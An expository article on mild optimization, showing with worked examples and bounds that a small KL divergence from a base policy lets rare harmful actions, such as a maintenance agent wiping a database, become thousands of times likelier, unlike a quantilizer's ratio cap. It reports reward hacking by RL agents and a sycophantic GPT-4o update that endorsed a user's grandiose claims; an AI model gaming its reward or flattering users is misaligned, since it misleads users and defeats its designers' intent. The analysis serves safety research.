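# Why a small KL divergence does not give the safety guarantee of a quantilizer

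## Policies, base policies and two ways to measure the distance between them

Developers who train an AI system to score well on some measure usually also limit, or at least record, how far its behaviour moves from where it started, because the measure never captures exactly what they want and a system that pursues it hard enough can behave in ways nobody intended. Two quantities can express such a limit. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is an average over everything the trained system does, while the max-divergence depends only on the action whose probability has grown by the largest factor. Developers of language models mostly use the KL divergence, but the safety argument for a quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of a trusted range of actions, depends on a limit on the max-divergence.

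### Policies, rewards and the KL penalty

A policy, written π, is the probability distribution from which a system draws its actions, and π(a) is the probability that it takes action a. For a chatbot, an action can be a whole answer to a prompt. The same model may give different answers to the same prompt, and there are vastly many answers that it could give but almost never does.

The base policy, written β, is the distribution we compare the trained policy with. It might describe how human workers do a job, or how a model behaved before reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a system tries actions and shifts towards those that earn a higher score. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, September 2026 version), developers most often use the instruction-tuned model, which has learned to answer questions by imitating examples, but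 sometimes use an earlier checkpoint from the reinforcement learning. The choice affects how to interpret a reported distance, because a policy can stay close to each successive checkpoint and still end up far from the original model.

The score usually comes from people at one remove. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model called the reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the chatbot then trains to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. That score is the proxy reward. What the designers actually want is the true reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the relation between them as

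U = V + X

where U is the proxy reward, V the true reward and X the reward error. The error is never zero everywhere, because the data are limited and the people who supply them have biases of their own.

In over-optimization, training pushes the proxy reward up, and the true reward first rises with it and later falls. A well-known case dates from April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a leading ChatGPT model, after training it partly on a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Lambert recounts in *Lecture 9* of a course on the subject that the new model validated nearly anything. When one user reported feeling like both a god and a prophet, the model endorsed the idea. Benchmarks had looked good and test users had preferred the new version, though expert testers thought something felt off. OpenAI withdrew the update after three days.

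The standard remedy is a penalty for moving away from the base policy. Training then looks for the policy that maximizes

E[U(a)] − λ · KL(π‖β)

where E[U(a)] is the expected proxy reward when the policy π chooses the action, KL(π‖β) is the KL divergence of the policy from the base policy, and λ is a number that the developers choose. (Many texts call this number β, the letter that stands for the base policy in these formulas.) It works as an exchange rate. With λ at 0.1, a change that adds two units of KL divergence pays off only if it raises the expected proxy reward by more than 0.2. A large λ holds the policy near its starting point, and a small one leaves it freer to chase the score.

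Sources give much the same reason for the penalty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a policy trained on the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds that the penalty steadies learning when the reward model is noisy or wrong. Kwa and his co-authors explain the hope that the reward model's errors will be small as long as the policy's answers stay within a range similar to the one the reward model learned from.

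Developers have set the strength of the penalty in different ways. According to Lambert's *Lecture 10*, from the same course, the first work to apply RLHF to language models set a target for the KL divergence and used a controller to adjust λ by at most 2 percent per step, raising it when the measured divergence was too high and lowering it when the divergence was too low. Later practice moved to a small constant λ, and several recent recipes use no penalty. The developers of GLM-5 removed the penalty to speed up learning, and those of Kimi K3 use neither a penalty nor a reference policy. Developers can still measure the KL divergence without penalizing it, as they did in one public training run of the open model OLMo 2, where λ was zero.

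### An average and a maximum

Both measures start from the density ratio,

π(a) / β(a)

which gives how many times likelier an action is under the policy than under the base policy. A ratio of 1 means that training has left the action's probability alone. A ratio of 10 means that the system now takes the action ten times as often. Each action has its own ratio, so a comparison of two policies involves as many ratios as there are actions, and someone who wants a single number has to decide how to boil them down.

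The KL divergence averages their logarithms, with each action weighted by how often the policy takes it:

KL(π‖β) = Σₐ π(a) · ln( π(a) / β(a) )

The max-divergence takes the logarithm of the largest ratio and drops the rest:

D∞(π‖β) = ln maxₐ( π(a) / β(a) )

KL divergence and max-divergence are measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Both are zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. A ratio cap is an upper limit R on the density ratio that holds for every action. It is equivalent to a max-divergence of at most ln R.

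The measures can differ even for a chatbot with only three possible actions. It can give a short answer, a long answer, or an answer that cites an invented source. Suppose training on one reward model makes it invent sources more often, while training on another makes it give long answers more often.

| Action | Base policy | Fabricating policy | Density ratio | Long-winded policy | Density ratio |
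|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Long answer | 0.49 | 0.50 | 1.02 | 0.76 | 1.55 |
| Invented source | 0.01 | 0.10 | 10 | 0.01 | 1 |

For the fabricating policy the KL divergence is

0.40 · ln 0.80 + 0.50 · ln 1.02 + 0.10 · ln 10 = −0.089 + 0.010 + 0.230 = 0.151 nats

and the max-divergence is ln 10, or 2.303 nats. For the long-winded policy the KL divergence is

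0.23 · ln 0.46 + 0.76 · ln 1.55 + 0.01 · ln 1 = −0.179 + 0.334 + 0 = 0.155 nats

and the max-divergence is ln 1.55, or about 0.44 nats.

The long-winded policy is slightly further from the base policy by KL divergence, but the fabricating policy, which makes up sources ten times as often as before, is much further by max-divergence. Both measurements are correct. Raising e to the power of the KL divergence gives a kind of typical density ratio (the geometric mean over the policy's own actions), which is about 1.16 for the fabricating policy. This ratio is low because most of what the chatbot does is about as likely as before. Only one of its three actions became ten times as likely, and the mean averages that increase with the ratios for the other two.

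The KL divergence is never larger than the max-divergence, because the first is an average and the second is the maximum of the same quantities. A small max-divergence therefore guarantees a small KL divergence, but the inequality does not give the converse. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) proves a more general result for the Rényi divergences, a family whose members differ in a parameter called the order. The KL divergence has order 1, the max-divergence has infinite order, and the value never falls as the order rises. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) describes the infinite-order divergence as having a similar interpretation to KL divergence, "but in the worst case sense".

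KL divergence depends on the order of the two policies. KL(π‖β) averages over the actions of the trained policy π, while KL(β‖π) averages over those of the base policy β. For the fabricating chatbot, KL(β‖π) is only 0.079 nats. RLHF uses KL(π‖β), partly because developers can estimate it without listing every possible answer. They sample answers from the trained model, compute the log-probability of each under both models, and average the differences.

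If the policy gives any probability to an action that the base policy never takes, the density ratio is infinite, and so are both divergences. A finite KL divergence in the first form therefore rules out actions that were impossible before training. This excludes very little for a chatbot, because a language model typically assigns at least a tiny probability to almost any string of text.

### KL divergence as a measure of optimization

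Because developers watch the KL divergence so closely, it has become their usual word for how hard they have optimized. Lambert explains that practitioners say "KL distance" to mean the "optimization distance" within training, and describes research on how best to spend a "KL budget". (The divergence is not a distance in the strict sense, since it changes when the two policies swap places.)

Research on over-optimization also uses KL divergence to measure how far a policy has moved from its base policy. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model to stand in for true human preferences and trained a series of smaller ones on its labels to serve as proxies. They tracked the scores from both kinds of model as the KL divergence grew. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) describes KL divergence in that study as a measure of how much optimization has occurred. Researchers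 at Anthropic trained against one reward model, tested against another, and plotted their results against the square root of the KL divergence.

KL divergence is a reasonable record of how far a training run has gone. It is less reliable for comparing optimization methods, because the same divergence evidently does not always correspond to the same amount of optimization. In the experiments of Gao and his colleagues, as Lambert summarizes them, reinforcement learning produced the same general rise and fall as best-of-n sampling (drawing n answers and keeping the one with the highest score), but with roughly ten times as much KL divergence.

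The LessWrong post *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base* moves from "little KL divergence, little optimization" to a claim about safety. It observes that game-playing systems of the 2010s often found bizarre ways to score well and that language models seem to do so less, and it asks how much of this is due to training methods that change action probabilities as little as possible. Suppose a model has learned that carrying someone's grandmother out of a burning house through the front door is good, and that leaving her inside is bad. If training changes its behaviour only slightly, the post predicts that the model will not start blowing up the house to get her out faster, even where that would score well, unless similar strategies have already worked for it.

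The author calls these takeaways uninformed and concedes that making such failures less likely does not rule them out. One commenter on the post is more sceptical, arguing that the KL term mainly keeps individual sentences natural and that a model can still cheat its reward blatantly at the end of several well-written paragraphs. Others in the alignment community have gone further than the post and described the KL penalty as a more elegant version of quantilization.

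The commenter's doubt concerns plans that span many sentences, but a more basic problem arises even with a single action.

### A one-in-a-million action

Suppose a company uses an AI agent for routine maintenance on its servers. Under the base policy, one of the agent's possible actions is to wipe the customer database together with its backups. It has a probability of one in a million per job and does a million units of harm. No other action does any harm. The expected harm of a job under the base policy is then

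0.000001 × 1,000,000 = 1 unit

and the company, which has lived with the base policy for some time, accepts that.

The company now trains the agent on a proxy reward, and the reward error might be large on this action. For instance, a score that counts free disk space would rate a wiped database very highly. If the trained policy wipes the database with probability p, the expected harm is a million times p. This equals the action's density ratio, because the base probability is one in a million. An agent that has become 10 times as likely to wipe the database does 10 units of expected harm per job. An agent that has become 5,000 times as likely does 5,000 units, even though it still behaves harmlessly on 99.5 percent of jobs.

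The company wants mild optimization, meaning an agent that pursues its goal only so far that rare, extreme actions stay about as rare as they were under the base policy. Suppose it measures the distance between the two policies and gets 0.1 nats. If that figure is the max-divergence, no action has become more than e^0.1, or about 1.11, times likelier, so the expected harm is at most 1.11 units. In practice the figure will almost certainly be a KL divergence, which does not give the same bound, so a small value does not establish that the agent is only mildly optimized.

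## What a quantilizer guarantees and why it needs a ratio cap

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer in 2015 for situations in which a score leaves out something its designers care about. A quantilizer seldom does anything strange, because its base policy seldom does, whereas a maximizer takes the top-scoring action however strange it is. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, describes a quantilizer with human behaviour as its base policy as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. LessWrong's reference page *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a design that engineers could build.

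### How a quantilizer chooses

To construct a q-quantilizer, rank all actions by proxy reward, best first. Go down the list adding up their probabilities under the base policy, and stop at the action where the total reaches q. Call this the threshold action. The quantilizer then uses these probabilities:

- π(a) = β(a)/q for every action above the threshold action
- π(a) = the remaining probability for the threshold action itself
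- π(a) = 0 for every action below it

The fraction q is a share of the base policy's probability, not of the number of actions. A thousand bizarre plans that the base policy almost never follows take up very little of the top tenth, even if they all score higher than every sensible plan.

Take the server-maintenance agent again, with a score that counts free disk space and with q = 0.1.

| Action, best score first | Base policy | 0.1-quantilizer | Density ratio |
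|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe the database and backups | 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 10 |
| Delete old logs, compress archives | 0.04 | 0.40 | 10 |
| Delete old logs | 0.16 | 0.59999 | 3.75 |
| Restart services | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 0.499999 | 0 | 0 |

Deleting old logs is the threshold action here, so it gets the probability that remains after the two actions ranked above it. With q = 1, the quantilizer copies the base policy. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer restricted to actions that the base policy takes at least occasionally.

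### Taylor's bound

The density ratio is 1/q above the threshold action and zero below it, so only the threshold action itself needs checking. Write t for that action. By construction, the base probabilities from the top of the list down to and including t add up to at least q:

β(t) + Σ β(a) ≥ q, summing over the actions above t

Dividing by q and rearranging gives

β(t)/q ≥ 1 − Σ β(a)/q = π(t)

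because the right-hand side is exactly the probability left over for t. Every action therefore satisfies π(a) ≤ β(a)/q, which is a ratio cap with R = 1/q.

Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. It might measure how much worse an action turns out, by the true reward, than doing nothing, with zero for any action that turns out better. Multiply both sides of the cap by c(a) and add up over all actions:

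E_π[c] = Σₐ π(a)·c(a) ≤ Σₐ (β(a)/q)·c(a) = E_β[c]/q

A quantilizer takes each action a with at most 1/q times the base policy's probability. Multiplying both sides of this inequality by the cost c(a) and summing over actions shows that the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the base policy's. This requires c(a) to be non-negative, since multiplying by a negative number would reverse the inequality. The bound holds even if the designers don't know the cost function, so it covers dangers they overlooked.

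In the maintenance example, the base policy causes 1 unit of expected harm per job, so a 0.1-quantilizer causes at most 10 and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100. In the table, the 0.1-quantilizer causes exactly 10 because it wipes the database once in 100,000 jobs. A maximizer would wipe it on every job. A quantilizer would need a q of 0.0002 or less to be 5,000 times as likely as the base policy to wipe the database, as the badly trained agent was in the earlier example.

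The same arithmetic applies to an old objection to designs that settle for "good enough", which is that such an agent might build a maximizer to get its result. If the base policy would do that once in a billion decisions, a 0.01-quantilizer does it at most once in ten million. But the cap restricts good actions just as strictly. The quantilizer will almost never choose a brilliant plan that the base policy finds once in a billion attempts unless q is tiny, and a tiny q weakens the bound on harm. The bound also covers only a single draw, and over a long series of decisions the factors of 1/q can multiply.

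### Why no weaker condition gives the same bound

Taylor's converse shows that protecting against every cost function requires a cap on every density ratio. A looser condition, such as a limit on an average, is not enough.

Suppose that a policy π satisfies E_π[c] ≤ R·E_β[c] for every non-negative cost function c. Pick any action a* that the base policy sometimes takes, and consider a cost with a single spike:

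c(a*) = 1/β(a*), and c(a) = 0 for every other action

Its expected value under the base policy is β(a*) · 1/β(a*) = 1. Under π it is π(a*)/β(a*), the density ratio of a*. The assumed inequality then gives

π(a*)/β(a*) ≤ R

and since a* could have been any such action, the cap holds for all of them. If the base policy never takes a*, put a cost of 1 on it instead. The base policy's expected cost is then zero, so the inequality forces π(a*) to be zero as well.

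The cap and the bound are therefore equivalent. If a policy exceeds the cap on even one action, the bound fails for some cost function, even if the policy stays well within the cap on every other action. The harm from the database wipe is such a cost, because it is concentrated on one action.

A condition weaker than a ratio cap may be enough if we assume more about the possible harms. For instance, if no action can do more than a certain amount of damage, the bound need not cover arbitrarily large harms. But the guarantee then depends partly on that assumption, which needs its own evidence.

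When the threshold action does not have to be split, every action a quantilizer takes has a density ratio of exactly 1/q. Its KL divergence (the average log ratio) and its max-divergence (the largest log ratio) are therefore both ln(1/q), which makes it easy to miss the difference between an average and a cap. A 0.1-quantilizer of this kind has a KL divergence of 2.3 nats and a density ratio capped at 10, but another policy with the same KL divergence may have no such cap.

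### Getting the most from a cap

Suppose the designers have chosen a cap R and want the policy with the highest expected proxy reward that the cap allows. If a policy within the cap gives some probability to one action while a higher-scoring action is still below its limit of R·β(a), moving probability from the lower-scoring action to the higher-scoring one raises the expected proxy reward. No such improvement is left only when the actions near the top have all reached their limits and the probability is used up, and the resulting policy is the quantilizer with q = 1/R.

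This makes the quantilizer a defence against Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target. Suppose that the proxy reward U differs from the true reward V by at most k on average over the base policy's actions. Nothing is known about the error on any particular action. In the worst case U is too high by the full amount k, and the whole error sits on the action with the largest density ratio. The policy's expected true reward could then be as low as

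E_π[U] − k·R

where R is that largest ratio. A quantilizer with q = 1/R has the same second term and at least as large a first term, so no policy has a better guarantee than the best quantilizer.

For a concrete case, let the proxy scores under the base policy be spread evenly between 0 and 100, over very many actions, and let k be 0.5. The top fraction q then has an average score of 100 − 50q, and the guarantee is

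100 − 50q − 0.5/q

Copying the base policy guarantees 49.5. A 0.1-quantilizer guarantees 90, the most for any q. At q = 0.001 the average score is almost 100, but the guarantee falls to about −400. If k were 50 or more, copying the base policy would give the highest guarantee.

The guarantee depends on the quantilizer choosing its actions at random. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that an agent can weigh the score against resemblance to human demonstrations and still have no guarantee if it settles on a single action. That action may be very unlikely under the base policy, but the agent takes it every time.

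Everitt, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, compare a quantilizer's random choice to shuffling data before running Quicksort, a sorting algorithm that is fast on average but slow on certain inputs. Programmers shuffle the data when they cannot rule out those inputs. An agent that always goes to the state with the highest observed reward may get no true reward if that observation is wrong, while one that picks at random from many high-reward states will probably avoid the corrupt one. In their model, rewards run from 0 to 1, the agent can stay in any state, and high-reward states are common. If at most 0.1 percent of the states have corrupt readings, a suitable quantilizer falls short of the best achievable average reward by no more than about 0.06.

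Everitt and colleagues also tested quantilizers on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile showed a reward of 1 but was really worth 0, and up to four goal tiles were worth 0.9. With four goal tiles, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent stayed on the corrupt tile and averaged a true reward of about 0.01, while the quantilizers averaged 0.67 to 0.77. With only one goal tile, the best quantilizer averaged 0.38, because choosing at random among high-scoring options works well only when most of those options are good.

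### The exact worst case

Taylor's bound uses only the average cost of the base policy. If we also know how the cost is distributed, we can work out the highest expected cost a capped policy could have. An adversary choosing the policy would raise the highest-cost action to R times its base probability, then do the same for the next highest, and continue until the probabilities add up to one. The resulting policy covers the highest-cost 1/R of the base policy's probability, and its expected cost is the average cost over that part.

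Risk analysts call this average the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which deals with low returns instead of high costs, equates the CVaR at level α with the worst expectation when any outcome's density can rise by a factor of at most 1/α. A cap of R therefore corresponds to α = 1/R. The adversary's policy is a quantilizer that ranks actions from most to least harmful. A proxy reward that happens to rank actions in the same order would produce the same policy.

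A formula by Rockafellar and Uryasev, which appears in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026), gives the CVaR even when an action has to be split at the threshold:

CVaR(c) = min over t of { t + R·E_β[max(c − t, 0)] }

Here t is a number we can vary. Setting t = 0 gives R·E_β[c], and the minimum over t is at most this value, so Taylor's bound follows.

The more concentrated the harm is, the closer the true worst case is to Taylor's bound. For the database wipe with a cap of 10, all the harm is in the worst tenth of the base policy, so the CVaR is 10 units, the same as the bound. Suppose instead that half of all jobs do 2 units of harm each and the rest do none. The average is still 1 unit and Taylor's bound is still 10, but the worst tenth averages 2 units, so no policy under the cap can do more than 2 units of harm on average.

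Developers may not know enough to calculate the sharper figure. A company that inspected 10,000 jobs done under the base policy would have only about a 1 percent chance of seeing even one database wipe, so it could easily conclude that the worst tenth of jobs were harmless.

### When the base policy's costs are hidden

Both calculations multiply the base policy's costs, so a quantilizer with a dangerous base policy has no useful guarantee. The guarantee can be useless even when the base policy does well overall. Taylor worried about butterfly effects, in which ordinary actions have enormous consequences, some good and some bad, that a very capable system might predict. Imagine that half of the base policy's actions eventually do 1,000 units of good and the other half do 1,000 units of harm. The average effect is zero, so nobody sees a problem. If the proxy reward ranks the harmful half first,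 a 0.1-quantilizer does 1,000 units of harm every time. Taylor's inequality still holds, because the base policy's expected cost was already 500 units before subtracting the benefits, which the quantilizer no longer produces.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives some support for the idea that a base policy can be safe. In its model, a highly capable agent with a flawed objective causes a catastrophe, while behaviour chosen without knowledge of the environment is harmless. For example, a humanoid robot run by an untrained network falls over, and a coding agent that acts at random at an electricity company would struggle to get even one change accepted. The paper also proves that, under a mild condition, optimising some proxy reward to a limited degree does better than the best uninformed policy.

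But that limit is a KL penalty, and the theorem is about average performance, so it doesn't protect against every possible cost. The starting point is also safe because it is incompetent. A language model that already writes working software is far from uninformed, so its developers need separate evidence that its expected costs are low. An untrained starting point would have little practical use anyway, because a quantilizer can make its rare successes at most 1/q times as common.

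Carey worked out what happens when the designers know only the base policy's net result. Carey splits the true reward into the proxy reward and a hidden reward I, so V = U + I, and assumes that the hidden reward averages at least −k under the base policy. (I is the reward error with its sign reversed.) Suppose also that no action has a hidden reward above b. Then b − I is never negative and averages at most b + k under the base policy, so Taylor's bound applies to it:

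E_π[b − I] ≤ (b + k)/q

and therefore

E_π[I] ≥ b − (b + k)/q

With q = 0.1, k = 1 and b = 0, the expected hidden reward is at least −10. If hidden benefits of up to 5 units are possible, this lower bound drops to −55, because those benefits could have offset larger losses in the base policy's average. Carey's results for this and two other assumptions follow.

| Hidden reward of each action | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed true reward |
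|---|---|---|
| At most b | A quantilizer | E_π[U] + b − (b + k)/q |
| At least −b | Maximizing the proxy or copying the base policy, whichever guarantees more | max U − b, or E_β[U] − k |
| No limit in either direction | Copying the base policy | E_β[U] − k |

If hidden losses and gains can be arbitrarily large, even a tight ratio cap doesn't bound the expected loss. Suppose the base policy takes each of two actions 10 percent of the time, and a new policy takes the first 11 percent of the time and the second 9 percent, with all other probabilities unchanged. No action's probability rises by more than a factor of 1.1. Suppose also that the first action has a hidden loss of L and the second a hidden gain of L. These cancel on average under the base policy, but the new policy has an average loss of 0.02·L, which grows without bound as L increases.

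Assuming an upper limit on hidden reward seems reasonable for a narrow task like server maintenance, because the score can include almost everything good about the work. The assumption is much harder to defend for a general agent whose actions have consequences far beyond the task. Designers of such an agent would have to assess the base policy's losses separately from its gains.

### Carey's experiments

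In 2019 Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated environments, each with a deliberately flawed proxy reward. In Mountain Car, a car has to climb out of a valley as quickly as possible, but the proxy reward is how far right it is. In Hopper, a robot should stay up and move forward, but the proxy reward is how far it leans forward at the ankle. In Video Pinball, the proxy reward is the game score, and the hidden reward is a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it can score points indefinitely. Carey had between 380 and 3,835 recordings of human play for each game and trained networks to imitate the highest-scoring ones. Carey gives the range of q as 0.125 to 0.5, but the plotted results use 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01.

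The quantilizers achieved a higher true reward than conventional reinforcement learning, which exploited the proxy reward in all three games. In Hopper, the 0.01-quantilizer was also substantially better than plain imitation of all the recordings, but quantilizers with larger q barely improved on imitation. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The claim in Carey's abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks is more favorable than these results.

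Of the three games, only Video Pinball had a hidden reward with an upper limit, so the theory gave a guarantee only for that game. Yet the quantilizers did best in Hopper. One possible reason is that Carey's agents were only approximate quantilizers. A network that imitates the top recordings learns from a limited sample and makes errors, and its training doesn't prevent it from taking some action far more than 1/q times as often as the people did.

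## What a small KL divergence allows on rare actions

A limit on the KL divergence restricts every action, but it restricts rare actions far less than a ratio cap does. The rarer the action, the larger the factor by which its probability can grow. We can calculate that factor exactly using only the probabilities that the two policies give to one event.

### Two outcomes are enough

Suppose that KL(π‖β) is at most d, where π is the trained policy and β is the base policy. For any event, such as a database wipe or a class of harmful answers, let ε be its probability under β and p its probability under π. How large can p be?

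Of the policies that give the event probability p, the one with the lowest KL divergence multiplies the base policy's probability for every action inside the event by p/ε, and for every other action by (1−p)/(1−ε). *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences* (Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss, 2026) gives a short proof. The proof starts from any policy and replaces the density ratios inside the event with their average under the base policy, then does the same outside it. This leaves the event's probability unchanged. The divergence is the base policy's average of r·ln r, where r is the density ratio, and the graph of r·ln r bends upwards, so averaging the ratios cannot increase the divergence.

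That leaves two outcomes, since the event either happens or does not, and the limit becomes

p · ln(p/ε) + (1−p) · ln((1−p)/(1−ε)) ≤ d

The left side is zero at p = ε and rises as p increases from there, so the largest possible p is the one at which the left side equals d. There is no simple formula for this p, but a few rounds of trial and error on a calculator will find it.

### A database wipe at 0.1 nats

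For the server-maintenance agent's one-in-a-million database wipe, ε is 0.000001. With d = 0.1, the largest p is 0.011916, or about 1.2 percent. Substituting it back confirms the figure:

0.011916 · ln(11,916) + 0.988084 · ln(0.988085) = 0.1118 − 0.0118 = 0.1000

An agent at this limit wipes the database on about one job in 84 and behaves just like the base policy on the rest. This makes a wipe nearly 12,000 times as likely as under the base policy and raises the expected harm from 1 unit per job to about 11,900.

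A quantilizer with the same KL divergence has q = e^(−0.1), or about 0.905, if its threshold falls between two actions. Its density ratio never exceeds 1.105, so its expected harm stays below 1.11 units. So two agents with the same KL divergence can differ in expected harm by a factor of more than 10,000. Even the agent described earlier, which wiped the database 5,000 times as often as the base policy, could have a KL divergence as low as 0.038 nats.

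*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* recommends KL regularization partly on the grounds that very bad outcomes that are unlikely under the base policy "remain very unlikely". This is true only in a weak sense. A probability of 1.2 percent is small for a single job, but a company running a few hundred jobs a day would probably lose its database on the first day.

### Why p falls only with the logarithm of ε

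The same calculation gives the following limits for other base probabilities, still at a KL divergence of 0.1 nats. The last column applies to a policy with a max-divergence of 0.1 nats, which caps the probability ratio at about 1.1.

| Base probability | Highest probability under the KL limit | Times likelier | Highest probability under the ratio cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 72% | 1.4 | 1.1 in 2 |
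| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 8.1 | 1.1 in 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.3% | 226 | 1.1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1.2% | 11,900 | 1.1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.68% | 6.8 million | 1.1 in 1 billion |
| 1 in 1 trillion | 0.47% | 4.7 billion | 1.1 in 1 trillion |

The two limits are fairly close for common actions. But when an action's base probability falls by a factor of a million, from one in a million to one in a trillion, the highest probability the KL limit allows falls by a factor of only about 2.5.

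The reason is that the event contributes p·ln(p/ε) to the divergence. Making the event ten times rarer under the base policy adds only ln 10, or 2.3, to the logarithm, so a small reduction in p is enough to bring the total back to d. For extremely small ε the other terms hardly matter, and p is close to

d / ln(1/ε)

Aigner-Horev and colleagues derive this limit. In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) proves the same scaling for a policy that chooses between one rare action and several common ones.

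The approximation is not a safe upper bound. For the database wipe it gives 0.72 percent, well under the true 1.2 percent. An inequality in *On Global Joint Lower Bounds in Zeroth-Order Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) leads to a bound that always holds:

p ≤ (d + ln 2) / ln(1/ε)

This gives 5.7 percent for the wipe. A version by van Erven and Harremoës, which uses 2/e in place of ln 2, gives 6.0 percent. Both are several times too high here, so it is better to solve the two-outcome inequality directly.

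A policy with a small KL divergence from a language model can still occasionally produce text that the model would practically never write. Kwa and colleagues searched for text that a reward model would score highly, and the best string they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the chatbot Llama 2, or a probability of roughly 1 in 10^582. They calculate that a policy producing the string 1 percent of the time would have a large KL divergence, 13.35 nats. But a policy limited to 0.1 nats could still produce it about once in 13,000 answers.

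If d is large enough, it no longer limits the probability of a given event. A policy that wipes the database on every job has a KL divergence of ln(1/ε), or 13.8 nats, so any d of at least 13.8 nats allows that policy. *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (2018) gives the same condition for its own bounds, which are informative only when the divergence is below ln(1/ε).

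We can also ask how small the KL divergence would have to be to do the work of a ratio cap. Making a rare event R times likelier requires a KL divergence of about

ε · (R·ln R − R + 1)

To keep a database wipe from becoming more than 10 times as likely, the company would need a KL limit of 0.000014 nats. For a one-in-a-billion action, the limit would have to be a thousand times smaller. If the base policy's actions can be arbitrarily rare, no KL limit above zero implies a ratio cap.

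### The worst case for any pattern of harm

The database example puts all the harm on one action. For a general cost c(a), the highest expected cost that any policy can have with KL(π‖β) ≤ d is

min over t > 0 of ( ln E_β[exp(t·c)] + d ) / t

Here E_β is an average over the base policy's actions, d is the KL limit, and t is a positive number chosen to minimize the expression. A larger t gives more weight to the most costly actions. Strictly, this minimum is an infimum, because the expression may only approach its lowest value as t grows.

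Risk analysts call this quantity the entropic value at risk. Ahmadi-Javid introduced it in *Entropic Value-at-Risk* as the tightest upper bound on the conditional value at risk obtainable from the Chernoff inequality, a standard tool for bounding rare events. Ganguly and Křetínský (2026) give the formula and its worst-case interpretation in *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty*. They write the KL limit as −ln α, where α is a confidence level, so 0.1 nats corresponds to an α of about 0.905. When the limit is zero, the measure equals the base policy's average cost. As the limit grows, the measure approaches the cost of the worst action the base policy ever takes.

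A short argument shows why no policy can exceed the formula. Rewrite the base policy's average as an average over the trained policy's actions, dividing by the density ratio to compensate. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so

ln E_β[exp(t·c)] ≥ E_π[ t·c − ln(π/β) ] = t·E_π[c] − KL(π‖β)

Rearranging gives

E_π[c] ≤ ( ln E_β[exp(t·c)] + KL(π‖β) ) / t

which holds for every positive t. A poor choice of t gives a bound that is valid but loose. For the database wipe, t = 0.00001 gives 12,179 units. The best choice, t = 0.0000094, gives 11,916, the same answer as the two-outcome calculation.

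The worst-case policy multiplies each action's base probability by exp(t·c(a)) and rescales the results to sum to one. It is the policy that maximizes expected harm minus a KL penalty of strength λ = 1/t. *The Risk Quadrangle in Optimization* (2026) writes the formula with λ instead of t.

Ordinary training with a KL penalty can therefore produce the worst case if the proxy reward favours the harmful action. Suppose that λ is 0.1 and that all the agent's actions score the same except wiping the database, which scores 0.94 higher. The policy that maximizes the penalized reward multiplies the odds of a wipe by e^9.4, or about 12,000. Its KL divergence is 0.1 nats, and it does about 11,900 units of expected harm per job. A reward error of 0.94 would be unremarkable on a scale where useful differences between answers are often of a similar size.

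How bad the worst case is depends on how the base policy's harm is distributed. Take the earlier example in which half of all jobs do 2 units of harm and the rest do none. The average is again 1 unit, but at 0.1 nats no policy can do more than 1.44 units of expected harm, against 1.11 under the corresponding ratio cap. If the cost follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the formula becomes

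μ + σ·√(2d)

which at 0.1 nats is less than half a standard deviation above the mean. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey of decision-making against worst-case distributions, solves this case too. For heavy-tailed costs, no t gives a finite value and the worst case is infinite however small d is, which *What's in a ball?* (2015) calls a major drawback of KL divergence.

A company rarely knows the whole distribution of harm, but it may know the average and the most harm that one job could do. For a given average and maximum, the worst distribution is the one in which every job does either the maximum harm or none. The database wipe, with an average of 1 and a maximum of a million, is an example. If the company lowered the maximum to 100 units, perhaps by keeping backups where the agent cannot reach them, and the average stayed at 1, the worst case at 0.1 nats would fall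 from about 11,900 units to about 8. So a KL limit can give a useful guarantee when something else keeps the largest possible harm small.

### What a KL limit does guarantee

If KL(π‖β) is finite, the policy π never takes an action to which the base policy β gives zero probability. This is why *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* prefers KL divergence to total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any one event. A limit of 0.1 on that distance would let a policy spend 10 percent of its time on an action the base policy never takes. A limit on KL(β‖π), the opposite direction, also allows such actions. A policy that copies the base policy 99 percent of the time and otherwise takes an action the base policy never takes has a KL(β‖π) of only 0.01 nats. According to Russo, limiting that direction mainly discourages a policy from dropping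 actions it used to take.

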